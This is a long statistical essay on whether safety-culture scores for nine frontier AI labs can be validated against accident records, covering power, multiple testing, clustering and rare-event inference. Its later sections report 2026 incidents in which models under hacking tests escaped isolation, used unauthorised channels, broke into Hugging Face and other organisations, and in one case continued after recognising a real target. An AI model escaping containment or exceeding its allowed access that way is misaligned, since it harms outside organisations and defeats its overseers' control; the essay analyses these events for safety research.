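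Gelman's position is narrower than his critics sometimes assume. In a reply published with Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, he writes that the main purpose was to understand what happens when people select results for significance. He rarely calculates these errors in his applied work because he rarely selects results that way. This suggests that researchers could partly fix the problem by publishing the correlation from nine labs whether or not it is significant, because the results of many such studies would average close to the true correlation. Any single study could still be far off. If the true correlation were 0.24, 95% of studies would find a correlation between 0.78 in the expected direction and 0.50 in the opposite direction.

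### Testing many indicators

The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators. If a researcher tested whether each one predicts accidents, and none did, about two would still be significant at the 5% level on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁷, or 85%.

With nine labs and 37 independent indicators unrelated to accidents, the strongest correlation with accidents would be 0.76 or more about half the time. Anyone who publicized that indicator would be reporting a chance result three times as strong as the benchmark.

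A researcher also has to choose an outcome. Testing the 37 indicators against security breaches, harm to users and releases of models that failed safety tests takes 111 tests, and five or six false positives would be expected. Trying different time periods, or leaving out a lab that seems unusual, adds more tests. A researcher can do all this honestly, because each choice can look sensible once the data are in.

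The usual correction, known as Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 37 tests, each p-value must be at most 0.135%, which raises the smallest significant correlation among nine labs from 0.67 to about 0.89. The power to detect a true correlation of 0.24 then falls below 1%, and any indicator that passed would show a correlation at least 3.7 times the true one. Even a true correlation of 0.82, which gives 80% power in a single test, would pass well under half the time.

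The Index's indicators are not independent. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition, the nine companies' grades for Risk Assessment and for Governance and Accountability have a correlation of about 0.90 when converted to grade points, so testing both is close to running the same test twice. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore below 85%, and Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary. But when a false positive does occur, several indicators will probably be significant together. A researcher could easily mistake this for independent confirmation when it results from the same few labs having a lucky or unlucky year.

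The safest approach is to choose one score, one outcome and one time period before seeing any accident data. Gelman prefers to put all the comparisons into a single multilevel model, which pulls noisy estimates towards their average and, he says, makes corrections for multiple comparisons matter much less. Both approaches limit false positives, but with so few labs, neither can do much to avoid missing real relationships.

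### The objection that nine labs are the whole population

A standard error normally describes the uncertainty that comes from studying a sample instead of the whole population. If there are only nine frontier labs and a study includes all nine, the correlation it observes is the population correlation, and significance tests seem irrelevant. Berk et al. call a dataset like this, where no more data could be collected even in principle, an "apparent population", and say that sociologists commonly apply statistical inference to such data.

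Sampling theory appears to support the objection. When a sample of n comes from a finite population of N, statisticians multiply the standard error by √((N − n) / (N − 1)). This factor is zero when the sample includes all nine labs, so there is no sampling uncertainty.

We can find out whether the labs with higher scores had fewer incidents in 2026 by counting the incidents, without a statistical test. But a claim that a score is valid is about accidents that haven't happened yet, perhaps at labs that don't exist yet. For that claim, the nine labs in 2026 are a small sample of the lab-years to which someone will want to apply the score.

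Chance also affects which labs have accidents. Two labs with the same habits can have different accident records in a given year because one happened to attract a more skilled attacker. If 2026 were repeated with the same nine labs and the same cultures, the accidents would be somewhat different, and so would their correlation with culture.

The nuclear study, for example, covered nearly every operating plant in the United States, so the finite-population formula would reduce the uncertainty to almost nothing. Yet the correlation with industrial accidents went from about zero to −0.25 within a year. The plants hadn't changed, so the choice of plants cannot explain the difference.

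The set of labs also changes. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced a December edition of the Index that covered eight companies. Seven months later the Index covered nine, because the Future of Life Institute had added Mistral. Over the same period, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A study of every company in the December edition would have been out of date by the summer.

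One weakness of the reply to the objection is that it treats the nine labs as a random sample from a larger set of possible labs, which they are not. A permutation test avoids that assumption. It keeps the nine labs and their accident records fixed, shuffles the culture scores among them in all 362,880 possible orders, and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one. If the scores and accident counts are reasonably spread out, the threshold for significance is again close to 0.67. So someone who rejects the idea of a larger population would still need about as strong a correlation to rule out coincidence.

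### What a null result would show

A study of nine labs would most likely find no significant correlation. The chance of this is 91% if the true correlation is 0.24 and 95% if it is zero, so a nonsignificant result would be very weak evidence for zero over 0.24. Someone who thought the two values equally likely beforehand would lower their probability for 0.24 only from 50% to 49%.

A significant result in the expected direction is more informative. It would occur 8.7% of the time if the true correlation were 0.24 and 2.5% of the time if there were none. Such a result would raise the same person's confidence to about 78%, if the researchers had run only one test. It would be reasonable to take its direction seriously but ignore its size.

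A confidence interval is more useful than the verdict "not significant". Suppose the nine labs show a correlation of 0.5 in the expected direction, which is twice the benchmark. On Fisher's scale that is 0.549, and adding and subtracting 0.800 gives −0.251 and 1.349. Converted back, the 95% interval is −0.25 to 0.87. The data are therefore compatible with a culture score that predicts accidents very strongly, not at all, or modestly in the wrong direction.

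Developers of a culture score will be tempted to blame a null result on low power. Gelman and Carlin describe this use of power calculations as an alibi for disappointing findings. The explanation is legitimate if they calculated power beforehand, using an effect size from outside the study, and were prepared to discount a significant result for the same reason. It is much weaker if they would have treated a correlation of 0.7 as good evidence for the score.

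Data from nine labs could still rule out very strong relations. If the observed correlation were zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.66 to 0.66, which excludes the −0.80 of the invented table. Nine labs would also be enough to test an auditor's claim that a score had a correlation of −0.9 with later incidents, because a relation that strong would produce a significant result 95% of the time. But ruling out the benchmark would take an observed correlation of at least +0.50, meaning that the labs with better scores had clearly more accidents. An observed correlation between the significance threshold of −0.67 and +0.50 would neither confirm nor exclude a relation of ordinary strength.

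## Whether more respondents, teams or survey rounds help

If nine labs are too few, researchers can still collect more data inside each one by surveying more employees, repeating the survey every year, or comparing teams instead of companies. The extra observations help only if they are reasonably independent of one another. That depends on the unit of analysis, the kind of thing a study compares. A study of whether labs with better cultures have fewer accidents compares labs, so it has nine units.

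### More respondents

Two statistics called intraclass correlations (ICCs) help show how much precision a lab's average score gains from more respondents. ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between organisations. It is zero if colleagues agree with one another no more than with people at other companies, and one if everyone at a company gives the same answer. ICC(2) is the reliability of an organisation's average, meaning the share of the variation in averages that comes from real differences between organisations rather than from chance in who answered.

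Researchers calculate both from F, a statistic that compares the variation between organisations with the variation among colleagues. With k respondents per organisation, the formulas are

ICC(1) = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

ICC(2) = (F − 1) / F

For the overall score in the nuclear survey, Morrow and colleagues report an F of 3.71 and an average of 46 respondents per site. ICC(1) is therefore 2.71 / 48.71, or about 0.06, and ICC(2) is 2.71 / 3.71, or about 0.73. Only about 6% of the variation in answers was between sites, and the rest was among colleagues at the same site. The site averages were still fairly reliable, because averaging 46 answers cancels out much of the disagreement among colleagues.

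Manufacturing data suggest an even smaller share. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, surveyed 3,952 production workers at 36 plants. They report an ICC(1) of 0.22 for plants, but this seems to be an error. Their F of 4.39, with about 110 workers per plant, gives an ICC(1) of 0.03. The same F gives the ICC(2) they report, 0.77, whereas an ICC(1) of 0.22 would imply an ICC(2) of 0.97.

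The reliability of an average from any number of respondents follows from ICC(1):

ICC(2) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

With 200 respondents per site, the reliability of the nuclear survey would rise from 0.73 to 0.92. The correlation a study can observe is proportional to the square root of the score's reliability, so it would grow by about 12% (√(0.92 / 0.73) ≈ 1.12). The next table starts from the average correlation of 0.26 in the nuclear study and shows how the same survey would perform with nine labs.

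| Respondents per lab | Reliability of the lab's average | Correlation a study could observe | Power with nine labs | Labs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 7% | 227 |
| 46 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 10% | 114 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 11% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 12% | 84 |

Collecting more than four times as many answers would raise the study's power by about one percentage point. The gain would be even smaller if frontier labs differed from one another more than nuclear plants do. With an ICC(1) of 0.20, 46 respondents would already give a reliability of 0.92.

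Who answers probably matters more than how many answer. If unhappy employees are more or less likely to respond, the average is biased, and a larger sample with the same bias reduces the margin of error without removing the bias. About half of the staff invited to the nuclear survey answered it. Zohar and Luria reached 88% by having workers fill in anonymous questionnaires during work hours, in the dining hall or training facility, and collecting them on the spot.

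Treating employees as the sample would be a more serious mistake. If nine labs each had 200 respondents, an analyst testing whether employees' answers are related to their lab's accident record would have 1,800 rows but only nine accident records, because everyone at a lab shares the same one.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) shows how misleading it can be to treat people in the same group as independent. In a study of the earnings of 18,946 Americans, the errors for people in the same state had a correlation of only 0.032. Yet for a factor that was the same for everyone in a state, the correct standard error was 3.7 times the one that statistical software produces by default. With 1,800 employees at nine labs and the nuclear survey's ICC(1), the correct standard error would be about 3.5 times the default. An analyst who used the default would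 find a significant relation between survey scores and accidents more than half the time, even if there were none.

### More survey rounds

Surveying nine labs every year for six years gives 54 lab-years, each pairing a lab's score with its accidents in the following year. These observations are not independent, because a lab with a good score this year will probably have one next year. The residual, which is the part of a lab's accident record that its score doesn't explain, can also persist. For example, a lab that is a popular target for hackers may have more accidents than its score suggests year after year.

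Cameron and Miller give an approximate formula for how much this dependence inflates the variance of an estimated slope, here the change in accidents per point of culture score. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. For T rounds, it is

design effect = 1 + (T − 1) × ρx × ρu

where ρx is the correlation between a lab's scores in different rounds and ρu is the correlation between its residuals. If both are 0.8, the design effect for six rounds is 1 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 4.2. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. Here it is 54 / 4.2, or about 13 labs.

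| Correlation between rounds (scores and residuals) | Design effect | Independent labs that nine labs surveyed six times are worth | Power if the true correlation is 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 54 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 24 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 13 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 11 | 10% |
| 1 | 6.0 | 9 | 9% |

Adding survey rounds hardly helps. With both correlations at 0.8, the effective sample size cannot exceed 9 / 0.64, or about 14 labs.

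The formula assumes that a lab's first and sixth rounds are as strongly correlated as two consecutive rounds. Cameron and Miller point out that this correlation usually fades with time, which makes the consequences less extreme. If the correlation is 0.8 between consecutive rounds, 0.64 between rounds two years apart and so on, the 54 lab-years carry about as much information as 18 independent labs. A study of the benchmark correlation would still have well under 20% power.

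The correlation between residuals could also be much lower than 0.8. If accidents are mostly bad luck, one year's luck barely predicts the next, and additional rounds help average it out. But the score would also correlate more weakly with any single year's accidents, so the study would have less statistical power with a single round.

Statistical software can estimate the dependence from the data instead of assuming a value. The usual method, cluster-robust standard errors, lets all the rows from one lab be related and assumes that different labs are independent. But it needs many clusters, which here are labs. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) cites a rule of thumb of 42 clusters, or perhaps 20 if they are all the same size. Cameron and Miller say that the uncorrected method produces too many significant results when there are few clusters, which can mean anything from fewer than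 20 to fewer than 50. MacKinnon (2025), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, also warns that the method can be seriously unreliable. With nine labs, it would be safer to average each lab's results across rounds and run a permutation test on the nine averages.

### Following changes within a lab

Repeated surveys, unlike a single survey, let researchers compare each lab with itself and check whether it has fewer accidents after its score improves. They subtract each lab's average from its scores and accident counts, which economists call including fixed effects. Anything about a lab that stays the same, such as its home country or legal structure, then drops out of the comparison.

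The cost is that the differences between labs drop out too, and these may be most of the variation in culture. What remains is small changes, which are harder to measure than levels. Suppose that the real culture at a lab has a correlation of 0.8 from one round to the next, and that each round samples different employees. With R for the reliability of a single average, the reliability of the change between two rounds is

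0.2 × R / (1 − 0.8 × R)

This is only 0.35 with the nuclear survey's 46 respondents, but it rises to 0.70 with 200 and 0.92 with 1,000. Large samples are therefore much more useful for tracking one lab over time than for comparing labs.

Industry-wide shocks are a bigger problem than noisy scores. If a new hacking technique caused more security breaches at every lab in one year, staff everywhere might also become more critical of their employer's security. Scores would then fall as breaches rose at all nine labs, even if culture had no effect on breaches. Six rounds at nine labs provide 45 year-to-year changes, but if most of the movement is common to the industry, these amount to closer to five independent observations.

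Researchers can deal with this by also subtracting each year's industry average, but that works only if the shock affects all labs equally. A lab with more users or a more capable model would probably be hit harder. Cameron and Miller note that errors can remain correlated within a cluster even with fixed effects, so the design effect doesn't disappear.

Reorganisations between survey rounds can also distort the results. A lab may merge its safety team into its product division, replace the executive in charge or double its staff. The survey score could then change because different people are answering, and the number of recorded incidents could change because a new manager counts them differently. A researcher would see a change in culture followed by a change in accidents, but couldn't tell whether either was real. Surveying more often would reduce this risk, but the rounds would be more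 alike, so each would add less information.

### Comparing teams inside one lab

There are many more teams than labs, and there is good evidence that teams differ in safety climate. In *A group-level model of safety climate*, Zohar (2000) surveyed 53 work groups at one manufacturing company about their supervisors' safety practices rather than company policy. He then counted minor injuries that needed medical attention over the next five months. Groups with a better climate had fewer of these injuries, after adjusting for differences in risk between groups and between individuals.

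Zohar and Luria's later study included 401 work groups. Supervisors have some freedom in applying company policy, so when production falls behind, one may tell workers to ignore a safety rule while another enforces it. By the same calculation as for plants, about 29% of the variation in answers about supervisors lay between groups. Zohar and Luria report 17%, but both figures are far larger than the 3% of variation in answers about top management that lay between plants. Over the three months after the survey, researchers observed each group at seven random times and recorded the percentage of safe behaviour, which had a correlation of 0.38 with the group's climate score.

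A lab with 134 teams could therefore study its own teams with 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.24. Teams in the same division share managers and projects, so the lab would actually need more than 134, but a large lab might have enough. Such a study could show whether a survey measures anything relevant to safety, and a survey that failed this test at several labs would be hard to defend.

### Why results for teams may not apply to companies

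A relation between teams can be reversed between companies. The next table shows three invented labs with three teams each.

| Invented lab | Culture scores of its teams | Incidents in those teams | Average score | Average incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60 | 4, 3, 2 | 50 | 3 |
| B | 50, 60, 70 | 6, 5, 4 | 60 | 5 |
| C | 60, 70, 80 | 8, 7, 6 | 70 | 7 |

Inside each lab, teams with better scores have fewer incidents, and the correlation between scores and incidents is −1. The correlation between the labs' averages is +1, and pooling all nine teams gives +0.32. One possible explanation is that Lab C does the most dangerous work and its managers built a strong safety culture for that reason. An auditor who validated the survey inside Lab A and then used it to rank the labs would put the lab with the most incidents first.

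The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from a relation between groups. Drawing conclusions about companies from a relation between teams is the same mistake in the opposite direction, which some researchers call the atomistic fallacy. Morrow and colleagues say for this reason that the results from Zohar's 53 groups are hard to generalise to an organisation's safety culture. Griffin and Curcuruto say in *Safety Climate in Organizations* (2016) that the confusion is common, and that even studies of teams often rely on theories about whole organisations.

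Zohar and Luria's data show that the level makes a difference in practice. They asked workers separately about top management and about their own supervisor, and had a senior inspector audit each plant for hazards such as noise, fire and toxic substances. (These correlations are positive because higher audit and behaviour scores mean better safety.)

| Climate score | Correlation with inspector's audit of the plant | Correlation with safe behaviour in the work group |
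|---|---|---|
| Top management (plant average) | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Direct supervisor (group average) | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Each score was better at predicting outcomes at its own level. The two climate scores had a correlation of 0.41, so a company's policies influence its teams. But a team survey would be a poor substitute for a company survey if the worst accidents depend on decisions by company leaders.

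That seems likely for frontier labs. A lab decides as a company whether to release a model that failed a safety test, and how much to spend on protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Every team at the lab works under the same decisions, so comparing those teams cannot reveal the effect of the decisions.

### What a lab would have to record and share

To run a team-level study, a lab would need records that most software companies probably don't keep in a usable form. The industrial studies are a reasonable model.

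| Record | How researchers obtained it in industry | Possible equivalent at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's team | Zohar and Luria collected anonymous answers by work group | A team code that only outside researchers can link to a team |
| Incidents, with date and severity | Payne and colleagues used one company database with the same definitions at all sites | Security breaches, skipped safety tests and near misses, attributed to teams |
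| How risky the work is | An inspector rated each plant from 1 to 10 for Zohar and Luria | Access to model weights, number of releases, use of autonomous agents |
| What people actually do | Zohar and Luria made random checks of each group | Random checks of whether teams completed required reviews |

The severity scale needs clear thresholds. At the company Payne and colleagues studied, a Level 1 fire caused less than $10,000 of damage, and Level 2 property damage ran from $10,000 to $150,000. Frontier labs would need similar definitions for incidents that rarely have an obvious dollar value. To combine results from several labs, those labs would all need to use the same definitions.

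Random checks are especially useful because they don't depend on teams reporting their own mistakes. Zohar and Luria also checked their observers' results against the senior inspector's separate ratings of workers' behaviour and found a correlation of 0.84 across plants.

The lab would then have to give outside researchers the team-level data, including a log of reorganisations, and let them publish the result even if the survey predicted nothing. Lab averages would not be enough, because they would leave the study with a single row of data. In a team of five, a manager may be able to guess who gave a low score. Combining small teams would help protect anonymity but leave fewer units to analyse.

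A lab could also run an experiment on its teams. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, randomly assigned supervisors to receive feedback or not. The feedback group had two individual sessions about how they combined safety and productivity in everyday conversations, based on reports from seven to nine of their workers. Random assignment meant that neither the danger of the work nor a supervisor's earlier record could systematically favour one group. A similar trial at a frontier lab could test whether changing how managers talk about safety leads to fewer incidents in their teams, but an auditor could not use it to judge whether that lab is safer than its competitors.

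## What can be inferred from few or no severe events

The power calculations for nine labs assumed accident rates that differ smoothly from one lab to the next. Severe events do not vary between labs in this way. Frontier labs had several security incidents in 2026 but no publicly known disaster.

### What counts as a severe event

A severe event here means a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. ETO's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

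None of the 2026 incidents comes close to being a severe event. The best known began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models were supposed to have no internet access and were running with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the isolation, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data.

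The other break-ins happened during tests by Irregular, a contractor that measures models' hacking ability for several labs. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but the test systems were connected by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Four of the six involved the same organisation, which had the same name as a fictional company in the test. The worst damage Anthropic found was the theft of credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

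OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had hacked a real website in an Irregular test for the same reason. Meta disclosed a similar breach of one company. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes a Google statement saying that the model stopped in all three cases.

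Nobody has reported a death or injury from these break-ins, and the known damage is stolen credentials, exposed data and repair costs. The break-ins are better described as near misses, since a model that can break into a company during a test could presumably do worse elsewhere. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot".

Lowering the severity threshold quickly raises the number of events counted. The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of one set of its tests, according to OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

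| What the researcher counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Publicly known incidents above SB 53's catastrophic threshold | 0 |
| Companies whose models entered outside organisations' systems | 4 |
| Outside organisations that Anthropic's models entered | 3 |
| Test runs in which Anthropic's models did so | 6 |
| Out-of-scope events in one set of UK government tests | 19 |
| Incidents at OpenAI, by the attorney general's count | 80 |

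Event counts depend on how public databases group and classify events. The OECD's incident monitor, whose entries are AI-generated, puts the three organisations affected in the Anthropic case into a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). It also separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. A harder case is British Columbia's lawsuit alleging that OpenAI failed to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. A researcher would have to decide whether a death that a company might have prevented counts as that company's accident.

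### No events in 27 lab-years

Suppose nine labs go three years, or 27 lab-years, without a severe event. If events happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per lab-year, the chance of seeing none in n lab-years is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

If no severe events occur in n lab-years, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the event rate at about 3 / n per lab-year. For nine labs with no events in three years, the limit is 3 / 27, or about 0.11 events per lab-year. Three years without a severe event are therefore compatible with an underlying rate of one a year across the nine labs.

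| Years without an event at nine labs | Lab-years | Highest rate compatible with the record, across all nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 a year |
| 3 | 27 | 1 a year |
| 10 | 90 | 1 every 3.3 years |
| 30 | 270 | 1 every 10 years |

The limit is not an estimate. The true rate could be far lower, and the record alone doesn't say how much lower.

A constant rate is also a generous assumption. Models from 2024 could not have carried out the Hugging Face attack, so the years in which labs ran those models provide little evidence about the risk now. If only the latest year is relevant, the limit rises back to three events a year.

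A record with no severe events can't validate a culture score. If the nine labs are divided into the four with the best scores and the five with the worst, the groups have 12 and 15 lab-years after three years. The upper limits on their event rates are then 0.25 and 0.20 per lab-year. The better-scoring group has the higher limit only because it contains fewer labs.

### When one or two labs have an event

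Suppose one of the nine labs then has a severe event, and it is the lab with the worst culture score. This is the strongest support a single event could give the score. But if the score were unrelated to accidents, the event would be equally likely at every lab, and it would happen at the worst-scored lab 1 time in 9, or 11% of the time. A ranking of nine labs therefore cannot reach significance at the 5% level when only one lab has had a severe event.

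If severe events hit two of nine labs, there are 36 possible pairs. The two worst-scored labs would be hit by chance 1 time in 36, or 2.8%, which is significant at the 5% level. No other pair would be significant. Even if the events hit the worst and third-worst labs, the chance of a result at least as favorable to the measure is 2 in 36, or 5.6%. The 2.8% also comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would double it to 5.6%, which is not significant.

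A useful score would usually fail this test. If the two worst-scored labs are each twice as likely as any other lab to have an event, and two labs have one, the chance that they are the two worst-scored labs is only about 8%.

People nevertheless draw conclusions about culture from a single event. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI replied that every major lab has identified the same problem. Investigators with access to internal records may be able to trace one accident to its causes, so Bonta could be right about OpenAI. But one accident is not enough to show whether culture scores predict accidents in general, even though OpenAI had the second-highest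 score of the nine companies in the July 2026 Index.

The same calculation can be done with real data from the break-ins of 2026, which hit more labs. They affected Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the four highest-scoring companies in the Index. If the other five had no such incidents, the probability that chance alone would produce this pattern is 1 in 126, or 0.8%. The correlation between overall score and having had a break-in would be +0.89, above the 0.67 needed for significance. Taken literally, this is strong evidence that labs with better scores are more dangerous.

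### Incidents that share a cause

That conclusion would be wrong, and the main reason is that the calculation treats each lab's incident as a separate piece of luck. All four companies had Irregular test their models, and one faulty setup could reach all of them. So the list of companies with an incident is largely a list of Irregular's customers with capable models. (Labs also differ in how well they detect incidents and whether they disclose them.)

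Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the public disclosures go back to one test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents", but Anthropic's report describes three different scenarios. Irregular benefits from a low count. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", as quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

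Woodward's count is better for measuring how many organisations suffered harm. Irregular's count is closer to the right number for validating a culture score, because only separate causes provide separate evidence about the labs. By the formula used for repeated surveys, four cases with a correlation of 0.8 between them carry as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent cases. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) similarly distinguishes four labs losing control of four models, which would be about what models can do, from one misconfigured test, which is about managing a supplier.

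The incidents still provide some information about individual labs. A lab chooses its contractors and can check their work, and Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have tested the connections beforehand or monitored the logs. The models also behaved differently, as Anthropic's oldest model in the incidents, Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic is cautious about drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

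The Hugging Face attack had a different cause, since OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated system instead of finding an open connection. But it also happened during a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so labs that run many such tests are more exposed to both kinds of incident. Labs' models can also affect each other directly, as when an OpenAI model in the UK tests reused a login token that another lab's agent had left in public.

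Shared causes also weaken the rule of three. If all nine labs depend on the same contractor or software, three years without a severe event are closer to three observations of one shared system than to 27 independent observations. The upper limit is then 3 / 3, or one shared failure a year, and each failure could affect all nine labs. The record would be compatible with up to nine affected labs a year, compared with one if the labs were independent.

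Counting test runs does not make up for having few severe events. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's figures come to about 1 in 23,500 runs. These large denominators overstate the evidence because thousands of the runs repeat the same scenarios on the same faulty setup. A lab could also lower its rate by running harmless tests more often.

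### Comparing rates and counting noise

With more events, a researcher could compare accident rates between labs with good and bad scores. For two groups with equal numbers of lab-years, the number of events needed in total for 80% power at the 5% level is approximately

N = 4 × (2.802 / ln(rate ratio))²

Detecting a doubled rate takes about 65 events, although other standard approximations give 68 to 74. Detecting a tripled rate takes about 26 events, and detecting a rate 50% higher takes about 191. If severe events happened once a year across the industry, detecting a doubled rate would take about 65 years.

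The formula also assumes that all the labs in a group have the same underlying rate. If they don't, one accident-prone lab in the lower-scoring group could produce the doubled rate by itself, for reasons unrelated to culture. Recording 65 events doesn't remove this problem, because the comparison still covers only nine labs.

A correlation uses the whole range of scores, but it suffers from noise in the counts. Suppose the labs average 0.5 events each a year, and that their true rates differ with a standard deviation of half that average, 0.25. The real differences contribute 0.25² = 0.0625 to the variance of the counts. Chance contributes as much variance as the average count, 0.5. The reliability of the counts is therefore

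0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.5) = 0.11

The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the accident counts' reliability. With a reliability of 0.11, a true correlation of 0.5 between culture and accident risk would appear as 0.5 × √0.11 = 0.17, and a study would need about 280 labs to detect it with 80% power. With nine labs the power is 7%, compared with 27% if researchers could observe the true accident rates.

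The benchmark of 0.24 already includes some of this shrinkage, because Beus and colleagues took it from injury records that also contain chance variation. Reducing it again by the full amount would overcorrect. But severe events at frontier labs are much rarer than workplace injuries, so 0.24 is probably too high for them.

### Counting lesser events or waiting longer

Counting more common events, such as break-ins during tests, security breaches and skipped safety checks, would make the counts more reliable. If labs averaged five such events a year, with the same relative differences between labs, the reliability of the counts would rise from 0.11 to 0.56, and the true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.37. The power to detect it with nine labs would be about 16%. At 20 events a year the power would be 23%, and it could not exceed 27% however many events were counted.

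The drawback of using lesser events is their weaker link to catastrophes. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with a lab's true rate of lesser events, and that this rate has a correlation of 0.3 with the lab's risk of a catastrophe. If the score were related to catastrophe risk only through lesser events, its correlation with that risk would be 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anything from −0.68 to 0.98.

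The link between less severe incidents and catastrophes probably depends on the type of catastrophe. Poor isolation and slow monitoring may let a model escape from a test whether or not it goes on to do enormous damage, so counting escapes would give some evidence about the worse outcome. An AI-assisted biological attack depends more on who uses a released model and how well its safeguards hold, so a lab with a perfect record in its tests could still be exposed. Industrial studies offer little help, since the chemical company study had too few of the most severe incidents and dropped them.

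Another option is to count events over more years. This works if each lab's risk stays the same, but safety cultures change. The table below still assumes 0.5 events per lab per year and a true correlation of 0.5 in the first year. Its last column also assumes that a lab's risk in one year has a correlation of 0.8 with its risk in the next, and that the score's correlation with risk weakens at the same rate.

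| Years of counting after one survey | Expected events per lab | Observed correlation if risk stays the same | Observed correlation if risk drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

With drift, the correlation peaks after about four years and then declines, because the later accidents happen at a lab that has changed since the survey. The 0.8 is an assumption. If scores went out of date within months, as they did at the chemical manufacturer that Bergman and colleagues studied, the best period would be much shorter. Repeating the survey every year would keep the scores current, but one lab's yearly results are not independent.

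### What incident reporting will add

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The office must publish what it learns once a year, and the state's schedule lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

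The first report may contain very little. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, so the Hugging Face attack was not reportable. Pho's (2026) *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that gap a mistake.

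The reports will also leave out the names that a validation study needs. CalMatters (2025) notes that the annual report will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which models were involved. The statute, as published by CounselStack, calls for "anonymized and aggregated information" and exempts individual incident reports from the state's public records law. If the first report shows no incidents for 2026, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three incidents a year for all covered developers combined. If it shows four, nobody outside the government will be able to match them to developers' culture scores.

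A wider duty to report would give researchers more events to count, though still only less severe ones. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, including conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential data. If developers also had to report what they found, events like those of 2026 would enter the official record.

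The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Its safety chapter has applied since August 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

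Some misbehaviour falls outside even these categories. In the wiki incident in that title, OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, without a security breach or measurable harm. OpenAI has promised a framework for disclosing such cases. If OpenAI sets its own criteria, its count will not be comparable with the counts of labs that use different criteria.

Regulators are better placed than outside researchers to compare incident reports with culture scores, because they know which company filed each report. The AI Office or the California office could make the comparison itself or give researchers confidential access to the reports. The comparison would require a common definition of an incident and a record of which incidents shared a cause.

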